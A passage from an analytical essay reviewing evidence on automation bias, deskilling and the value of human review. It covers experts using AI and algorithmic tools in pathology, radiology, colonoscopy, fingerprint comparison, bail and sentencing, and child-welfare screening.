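She may still not be biased. Assume that every case has two possible answers. Working alone, she would disagree with the tool in 230 cases. She would be right in 40 of them and the tool would be right in the other 190, or 83%. If she knows nothing else about a case, she should accept the tool's answer whenever they disagree, even though she would then catch none of its errors. To do much better, she needs information that distinguishes the 40 cases from the 190, such as knowing that the tool does badly on one type of patient. She is biased if she has that information and lets the tool's answer outweigh it, but the totals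 don't show whether she had it.

Comparing totals also assumes that every mistake is equally bad. With the tool, she makes 20 more mistakes on the 50 cases and 171 fewer on the rest. If a mistake on one of the 50 were more than about 8.5 times as harmful as a mistake elsewhere, she would do less harm working alone. This could happen if, say, the tool mostly failed on rare and aggressive cancers.

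The benefit also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If she kept the same habits with a worse tool, it would stop helping her once it was wrong in about 31% of cases. Experimenters often plant errors at roughly that rate or higher, because if errors were rare they would need thousands of cases to learn anything. Overall accuracy in such an experiment is therefore a poor guide to whether a real tool helps. It is more useful to look at what experts do when the advice is wrong.

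### How far wrong advice moves an expert

Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, partly because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates that a sample meets that threshold when it is really below it, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

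Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate this percentage for 20 images. The experts did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a working system, and the researchers did not plant any errors. It was very accurate on about half the images and often far from correct on the others, probably because it was trained on only one of the three collections that the images came from.

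On average, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate. Without the countdown, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and by 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, they were off by 15.3 points alone and by 12.2 with the AI.

The results look worse if we count only which side of the 25% threshold each estimate fell on. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, an expert switched from her original side of the threshold to the AI's. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right judgement with a wrong one 38 times. Advice can improve average accuracy and still introduce more mistakes than it corrects, because some of the improvement makes no difference to the patient. Moving an estimate from 85% to 70% when the truth is 65% makes it much more accurate, but the sample would be sequenced either way because both estimates are above 25%.

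Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 overturned judgements by all 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review had found in other medical specialties. This rate understates how easily the experts were misled, because bad advice can overturn a correct judgement only when the expert was right and the AI was wrong, and many of the 560 judgements cannot have met both conditions. If 150 did, the experts gave in about a quarter of the time. On the other hand, some of the 38 might have changed anyway. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, and an expert who estimates 24% one week could easily estimate 26% a fortnight later.

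The researchers also looked for anchoring, which is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. They used a measure called the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, she has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored it, and 1 would mean she adopted it. In a statistical model based on the same idea, the experts gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44 and their own first estimate a weight of 0.55.

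Rosbach and colleagues treat this as evidence of anchoring, but they also mention that a weight of about 0.5 is generally a rational way to use independent advice. The figure alone therefore can't show that the experts relied on the AI too much. It is more revealing to separate the cases by who had been closer to the truth. When the AI had been closer, its prediction got a weight of 0.74. When the expert had been closer, it still got 0.30. So the experts could partly tell good advice from bad, but the bad advice pulled them too. (The contrast probably flatters them a little. If an expert's first estimate was a careless slip, her second would tend to be nearer the truth, and so nearer a good prediction, even if she never looked at the AI.)

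A weight of 0.30 can be enough to change a patient's treatment. Suppose 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the pathologist correctly estimates this, but the AI predicts 60%. With the weights for poor advice, the model gives a final estimate of about 33%. She has resisted most of the AI's error, but her estimate still puts the sample on the wrong side of the threshold.

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, produced much more dramatic figures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, although the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct,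 to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong.

Right advice may account for part of the 60-point gap, so the gap may overstate the damage that wrong advice did. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with radiologists reading without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication. If the least experienced group would have rated 50% correctly on their own, then right advice added about 30 points and wrong advice took away about 30. A wrong rating on a scale with several categories is also not necessarily a missed cancer.

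Other research does have the missing comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what they achieved without advice. This result counts against the idea that experts can always fall back on their own judgement. Right advice raised their chance of a correct decision "by a factor of ten", according to the review, which presumably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

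### Experience and training

The mammography experiment compared three levels of experience, and the benefit of experience showed up almost entirely when the advice was wrong.

| Radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

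When the tool's suggestions were correct, the novices were nearly as accurate as the veterans. A hospital that monitored only its overall results with a reliable tool might conclude that it no longer needed the veterans, and would discover its mistake when the tool failed. Experience reduced the problem but did not remove it, since even the veterans got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

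The pathology results also link greater experience with lower reliance. Rosbach and colleagues grouped the 28 experts into four bands, from less than 5 years' experience to more than 15. Each higher band was associated with a fall of 0.06 in their measure of reliance, which runs from 0 to 1. This implies that the most experienced experts would score 0.18 below the least experienced, although only two experts had less than five years' experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

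Lower reliance isn't always an improvement, though. The measure counts reliance on good advice as well as bad, so a veteran who ignores all the AI's predictions will score very well but miss anything useful in them.

How confident experts feel while using a tool seems to be a poor guide to whether they are relying on it too much. Experts who felt surer when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt surer while using it relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the AI. It is unclear whether confidence led to reliance or the reverse, because seeing a prediction close to one's own estimate would make most people more confident.

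Professional experience is different from training in how AI goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written descriptions. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wanted, read recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

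Three reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in marked the diagnostic reasoning. The doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% and the others 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

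The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If all the harm fell on those three, the doctors lost about 28 points on each, which is a large loss given that they had just spent 20 hours learning to be careful. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so a newer model would not necessarily have changed the result. It might have made wrong advice rarer, but the trial measured how doctors respond to wrong advice when they get it.

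The trial shows that doctors were still vulnerable to automation bias after this kind of training, but not whether the training helped. Every doctor had taken it, so nobody knows how an untrained group would have done, and the loss might have been 25 points instead of 14. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT. Its result is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's stronger claim that training can't prevent automation bias, but doesn't establish it. In a later trial with 72 trained doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showing them cues about the advice's accuracy raised their scores by 7.6 points, so training had evidently left room for improvement.

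Half the recommendations in the flawed group were deliberately wrong, and nobody told the doctors that the chatbot was less accurate than usual. Doctors who know that a chatbot is usually right have good reason to take its suggestions seriously, so their reliance on it was partly reasonable. But they also had reference sources and an average of twelve and a half minutes per patient, so they could have found at least some of the errors.

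Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. The doctors apparently made too little use of good advice. An experiment that only counts how often experts follow planted errors would make them look careful. The same paper notes that most of the randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. A doctor seeing a real patient can ask another question or repeat the examination, but may also be interrupted, so it is hard to guess whether doctors would catch more or fewer errors in the clinic.

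### Where experts look

In the experiments described so far, the tool recommended an answer. A tool can also influence an expert just by arranging what she sees. When investigators find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer can search a database for similar prints and list them for an examiner to compare with the print from the scene. Because the list contains no verdict, the computer may seem to leave all the judging to the examiner.

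Dror and Wertheim tested this in a study published in 2012. They gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 of these lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Only some lists contained the matching print, and the researchers controlled its position, placing it first, last or close to either end.

The position of the match in the list affected the examiners' decisions, especially when they spent less time on a comparison. When examiners declared a wrong match, they were more likely to choose a print near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. The computer's similarity scores did not affect their decisions. This is a little surprising, since a number seems a more obvious source of bias than the order of a list. Perhaps examiners had learned to be wary of the scores but had never thought of the order as advice.

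Some of this reliance may be justified. The search program is designed to put the best candidates first, so an examiner with a hundred lists to get through has a reason to spend longer at the top. Missing a match in fifteenth place could be an acceptable result of a sensible policy. Declaring a wrong match is harder to excuse, because the examiner had both prints and was supposed to compare them. All 23 participants were practising examiners doing their usual work, so professional training had not removed the effect, and the experiment was more realistic than any of the medical ones.

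AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, describes an eye-tracking study that gives more direct evidence about attention. When the AI's suggestion missed a cancer, the median radiologist's sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% to 39%. Radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for shorter periods. These are omission errors, and they fit the attention account well, since the radiologists seem to have searched less carefully when the AI had found nothing. But the shorter gaze could be partly a result of the misjudgement, because people look longer at things that already worry them, and a radiologist who had decided that a shadow was harmless would look away sooner.

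If attention is the problem, time pressure should make it worse. The pathology experiment tested this with the ten-second countdown, and the results were mixed. Under the countdown, the weight that experts gave the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and their reliance score rose from 0.48 to 0.54. But experts abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the AI's prediction equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280. In those cases, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4). Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the bias became more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread in both, the difference could easily be chance. A countdown on each image also does not closely resemble the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of specimens waiting.

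The order in which an expert sees information can also matter within a single case. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong when they first read an explanation written by a language model. The pathologists' estimates suggest that experts can't completely set a suggestion aside and start again, which makes the order more important.

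### No test of this kind on DNA analysts

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers gave DNA analysts deliberately wrong output from probabilistic genotyping software and counted how many noticed. The large exercises in which laboratories interpreted the same mixtures instead measured how much analysts' choices differ and how often their conclusions are wrong. In interviews by Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues, analysts described catching bad results from STRmix, and one added that someone who wasn't paying attention might have accepted the first run. Accepting it would have been a commission error, but nobody knows how common such errors are.

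Figures from medicine can't be assumed to hold for DNA analysts. Analysts usually don't have a ten-second time limit, and their manuals tell them which diagnostic figures to look at, so they might do better than the pathologists. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as it gets harder to check an output independently. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again and a fingerprint examiner can look at both prints, but an analyst with a faint mixture of four people's DNA has a graph that may be consistent with hundreds of explanations.

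An experiment could be fairly simple. Researchers could take mixtures of known composition, run some through the software with the wrong number of contributors or an artefact left in, and put the results among ordinary files for analysts to review. They would also need to show some analysts the same samples without the software's output, to separate errors the analysts overlooked because of the software from errors they would have made anyway.

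The researchers would have to plant errors that an analyst could detect, such as a genotype for the main contributor that doesn't fit the tallest peaks. An analyst who accepted that genotype would either not have looked at the graph or have given the program too much weight. If she accepted a ratio for a faint contributor that was ten times too high, it would show neither, because nothing in the file would contradict the ratio, and telling her to be more vigilant wouldn't help her catch it.

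## How judgement changes when a tool is in daily use

An experiment can show how an expert responds to a wrong suggestion in one afternoon, but researchers have to study people at work to find out what happens after months of using the tool. By then the expert has used it with real patients or defendants, a queue of other cases, and a career that might suffer if she gets one wrong. Researchers usually can't plant errors in a workplace or decide who gets the tool, so it is harder to tell whether the tool caused a change.

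### Finding polyps without the AI

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with a tool for some time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so doctors remove them. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking possible polyps on the screen.

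Four Polish centres installed such a system in late 2021. They were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares these with colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was installed. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If the AI caused the fall, then for every 1,000 patients examined without it, there were about 60 whose adenomas doctors missed but would have found before. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

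The centres also became busier at the same time, though. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not test either idea.

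The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI was introduced. But they did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy.

The results with the AI switched on are awkward for the deskilling explanation. In the same later months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with its help, which is lower than the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of AI may have exaggerated its benefits, because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it. That could be true, but it doesn't explain why doctors with AI did no better than the same doctors before it. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both figures would make sense. (The difference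 between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance.)

The missed adenomas were apparently not the most dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas found per unaided colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian and Polish rates measure slightly different things.

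| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish doctors may have done worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect wears off when doctors stop using it.

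This is better evidence than the Polish study in some ways, since it covered 5,013 colonoscopies and planned the comparison in advance. But it does not rule out deskilling. The experienced doctors' result is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it might have missed the same loss if the Polish doctors were mainly missing small adenomas. And the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so perhaps they took little notice of it, in which case they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

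A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, which tests the idea that switching between working with and without AI causes the loss of skill. According to *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept them. This counts against the Polish result, because these doctors also worked both with and without AI. However, this was a single hospital, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

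The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the Japanese data, doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial polyps. If so, a doctor could have a better detection rate with the AI and still be worse at finding the large adenomas and cancers that matter most. Alternatively, sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI, although the researchers had matched the two groups on the characteristics they recorded.

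The evidence that AI causes lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is weak. It is more plausible that some doctors look less carefully when the AI is off, but the studies disagree about that too. Three of the researchers behind the Polish result, replying to letters about their study, described it as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps can concentrate on seeing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They compare this to what happened with calculators and autopilots, and add that reallocation becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills people need when the automation fails or misleads them.

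That condition is quite demanding. Few people need long division to notice that a calculator has given an absurd answer, but a doctor can't notice a polyp that the AI has missed unless she can find polyps herself, a skill she may be practising less. A DNA analyst who checks software against her own reading of the peaks is in a similar position, though nobody seems to have measured whether analysts read mixtures less well than they used to.

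### Judges who depart from the score

In July 2002, courts across Virginia began using a risk score when sentencing people for drug, theft and fraud offences. The state hoped to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer added up points for things like age, employment and criminal record. If the total was low enough, the judge saw a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

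Anyone could do this calculation by hand, so it easily satisfies the first premise of the "just a tool" argument, but it still changed sentences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, two groups that should have been very similar. Judges could have rejected the recommendation in every case, but defendants who barely qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

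Judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the score recommended for diversion. They didn't have to justify refusing diversion, because an ordinary prison sentence within the state's guidelines still counted as compliant.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the score's overall effect by comparing how sentences changed for defendants who were eligible for it and for those who weren't. Total incarceration among nonviolent offenders stayed the same, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The comparison is valid only if the two groups' outcomes would have followed similar trends without the score. Most convictions came from guilty pleas, so prosecutors probably made some of the choices that Stevenson and Doleac attribute to judges.

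Some of the judges' departures from the recommendations make sense if they had a goal that the score left out. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth counted against them in the score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. The chance of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, when it would have risen by 15 if the courts had followed every recommendation.

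Whether those departures improved outcomes depends on which outcomes one cares about. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) used a simulation to show that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. A supporter of the tool could say, with some justification, that judges kept low-risk people in prison for no good reason, and a critic could say, also with some justification, that they protected teenagers from a formula.

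Mistakes are easier to identify in bail decisions, because when judges decide whether a defendant can go home before trial, the law tells them to consider only the risk that he will miss court or be arrested for something else. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large city in the eastern United States where an algorithm recommended release or detention. Between 2016 and 2020, judges overrode it in 18% of cases. Out of every 100 defendants, they detained about ten whom the algorithm would have released and released about eight whom it would have detained.

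The researchers could not count how many of those decisions went wrong, because when a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. They also needed to separate skill from leniency, since a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them get into trouble. So they asked how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same number of people as the judge.

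Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of those released miss court or commit new offences. If only 11 would have done so had she released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, her departures from the scores led to two more people missing court or offending. She detained some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants, so the researchers estimated how those people would have behaved from the records of similar defendants whom other judges had released. This works because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random.

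By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about the same experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often and in similar cases. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The more successful judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

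These estimates depend on a statistical extrapolation and cover only one city, but the researchers got similar results with several other methods and definitions of misconduct. The study is strong evidence that the power to reject an output can make decisions worse, though it doesn't show that nine out of ten experts should always obey their software. An expert who overrides a tool is exercising judgement, which is enough to satisfy the second premise of the "just a tool" argument, but human oversight is valuable only if she tends to override the right cases.

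### Call screeners and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, using records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If the program gives a score of 18 or more for the risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

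The county later discovered that the program had been getting some inputs wrong. For example, it sometimes read a zero where there should have been a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label. These errors created almost the same conditions as an experiment that nobody has run on DNA analysts, although they were accidental and the cases involved real families.

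Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those given the label by mistake. They handled errors even better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label about equally often, whatever score they saw.

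They could do this because they had more than the score to go on. They had heard the phone call, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history even if the program had read it as zero. They had also learned the job before the program existed, so they were used to making sense of those records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who join later, and have always had a score, will do as well.

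This may not quite have been error detection, because there is no sign that the workers figured out what was wrong with the program. A worker who heard a frightening call and sent an investigator would have "corrected" a low score without suspecting that the score was wrong. But the workers did not ignore the program. After it was introduced, they investigated more of the cases it rated highest and fewer of those it rated low. They seem to have treated the score as one piece of evidence, which is how people who call software a tool say they use it.

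The study has other weaknesses. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly judged the workers against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction, so a case with a corrected score of 12 might have involved a child in serious danger. The workers were less successful with scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. 57% is still more than half of the families the program had wrongly labelled.

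Two randomised trials have since tested whether scores like these help children. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm in a trial with a sample of 4,681. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and workers shifted their investigations towards children at greater risk of harm. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a score along with the usual records, more of the children at highest risk received services or went into foster care, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed.

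These results are consistent with the ones on bail because the studies made different comparisons. The child-protection trials compared people who had a score with people who didn't, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had a score with the score on its own. A tool can improve someone's decisions even if most of their departures from it are mistakes. So the bail study can't show that judges would have done better without the algorithm, nor can the trials show that the workers' departures from the score did any good.

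### Having a tool and not using it

Experts may also reject a tool that would help them. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found aversion in predictions about the future, such as sales or students' grades, and automation bias in tasks like flying or diagnosis, where someone could in principle look up the right answer. That may be partly because even a very good forecasting tool will often be wrong, which gives people a reason to stop trusting it.

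Aversion to a tool is easy to confuse with good judgement about it. Virginia's judges may have used their scores less over time because they had learned that the scores added little to what they already knew. The scores predicted reoffending, but only weakly. In Norway, the sound the AI made when it marked a polyp annoyed some endoscopists, and false alarms could wear them out. Doctors who ignore the alerts for that reason may be right that they are a nuisance and still miss a polyp.

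Lebovitz and colleagues studied three hospital radiology departments that used AI tools without being able to see how the tools reached their answers. In only one department did radiologists use the output in their reasoning. In the other two, a radiologist could see an AI result and still make her diagnosis without considering it. Three departments are too few to establish how common each pattern is, but the study does show that a department can install a tool without its radiologists using the output in their diagnoses.

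Interviews with public-sector staff in the United Kingdom have also found that outright deference is rare. Such interviews are useful evidence of how people see their own work, but people may not notice a tool's influence on them. A Virginia judge who gave a shorter sentence to someone just below the cutoff could truthfully have said that she considered every case on its merits.

"Automation changes judgement" can mean that an expert loses a skill, defers to the tool, ignores it, or uses it selectively. The same person might do several of these in one week. Which is most likely seems to depend partly on whether the expert has information that the tool lacks, as the call screeners did. But extra information isn't enough by itself to improve decisions. All the bail judges got a report with details that the algorithm had not used, and most of them made worse decisions by using it.

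### Blame, workload and feedback

A recommendation can change how much blame a person risks when making a decision. A judge may face public anger if she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but if she detains someone who would have been harmless, nobody will ever know. A recommendation to release gives her some protection from blame.

Good evidence for this comes from Kentucky, where bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. The economist Albright found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions had not. The judges were therefore not responding to new information about risk. Albright thinks the recommendations made mistakes less damaging to judges by reducing their liability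 for them.

Blame can also make judges follow a tool more closely. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did not make the judges noticeably more accurate.

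Similar pressure may affect doctors. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, told the Science Media Centre that a doctor who might have to defend overruling an AI could find agreeing less risky. That is plausible, but the colonoscopy studies did not test it. The call screeners turned down about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Perhaps the approval made this easier, because the supervisor then shared the responsibility.

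There is less evidence on workload. The call screeners had time to look through the original records. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. The Polish doctors' caseload nearly doubled. None of these studies compared the same experts using the same tool at different workloads, so they don't show whether busy people check less, though that is plausible.

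Feedback may be a bigger problem, since experts can't learn when to override a tool unless they find out how their overrides turned out. A bail judge finds out only what happens with the people she releases. She may also learn the wrong lesson from a vivid case. Angelova and colleagues found that after the less successful judges heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants, and their accuracy did not improve. An endoscopist gets laboratory results for the polyps she removes, but if she leaves one behind, she may hear nothing about it unless the patient comes back years later with cancer.

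## Working arrangements that keep the expert's judgement independent

An expert's review of a tool's output can lose more money than it saves, though employers often assume it can only help. Suppose a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, each error costs $5,000, and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors. Her review saves 0.02 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $40 a case. But if she also wrongly overrides 1% of the tool's correct outputs, at the same $5,000 each, she loses 0.98 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $49 a case. Her employer would be $9 a case better off without the review, even before counting her pay.

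More generally, let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, q the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and f the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review pays only if pq is greater than (1 − p)f, which means

p > f / (q + f)

If a reviewer corrects 40% of the tool's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs, her review reduces errors overall only when the tool is wrong more than 2.4% of the time. So a reviewer who was useful when the tool was new can start to introduce more errors than she corrects as it improves, even if she works exactly as well as before.

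Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, studied 12 experts who scored teaching videos with an AI system's help. The researchers replaced some of the system's scores with wrong ones. The experts caught 44% of these and wrongly doubted 10% of the correct scores. If they had overridden every score they doubted, they would have corrected more scores than they spoiled only if the system was wrong more than 18.5% of the time. That is a harsh way to judge them, because doubting a correct score does less harm than overriding it. The experts' own scores also became more accurate with the system's help, at least by a reference standard that took the system's comments into account.

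A quick check in the likeliest place for an error can be worthwhile even when a full review would take too long. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which the reviewer was an AI model, so it is only indirectly relevant to people. The test counted each lookup of a line in a company's accounts as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. A single lookup caught 32% of the errors, so it would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 1.6%.

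### Should the tool be there at all?

Governments have often required human review without this kind of evidence. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and argued that most people cannot do what the policies ask, and instead follow bad advice and override good advice. It also argued that requiring review makes a poor tool look safe and lets the agency blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

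Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigation, not the software, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the detective. He also describes an Austrian employment agency that praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, then called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

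Green also discusses *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing so long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, since a score that isn't allowed to change any decision is useless. His criticism is slightly unfair to the court, because evidence can change the outcome of a few close cases without determining the rest. But he is right that if the score is allowed to change any outcomes, somebody needs to establish that it is good enough to do so.

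Green would require agencies, before adopting a tool, to publish evidence that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The public would then have to approve.

One reply to Green is that some people do oversee tools well. The child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges, and they had information that the program lacked. People also don't always defer to machines more than to each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which radiologists reviewed a first opinion from either an AI system or a colleague. The odds that they would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Even so, final decisions were less accurate when the AI went first, because its opinions were worse. This rather supports Green, since good reviewers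 did not make up for a weaker tool.

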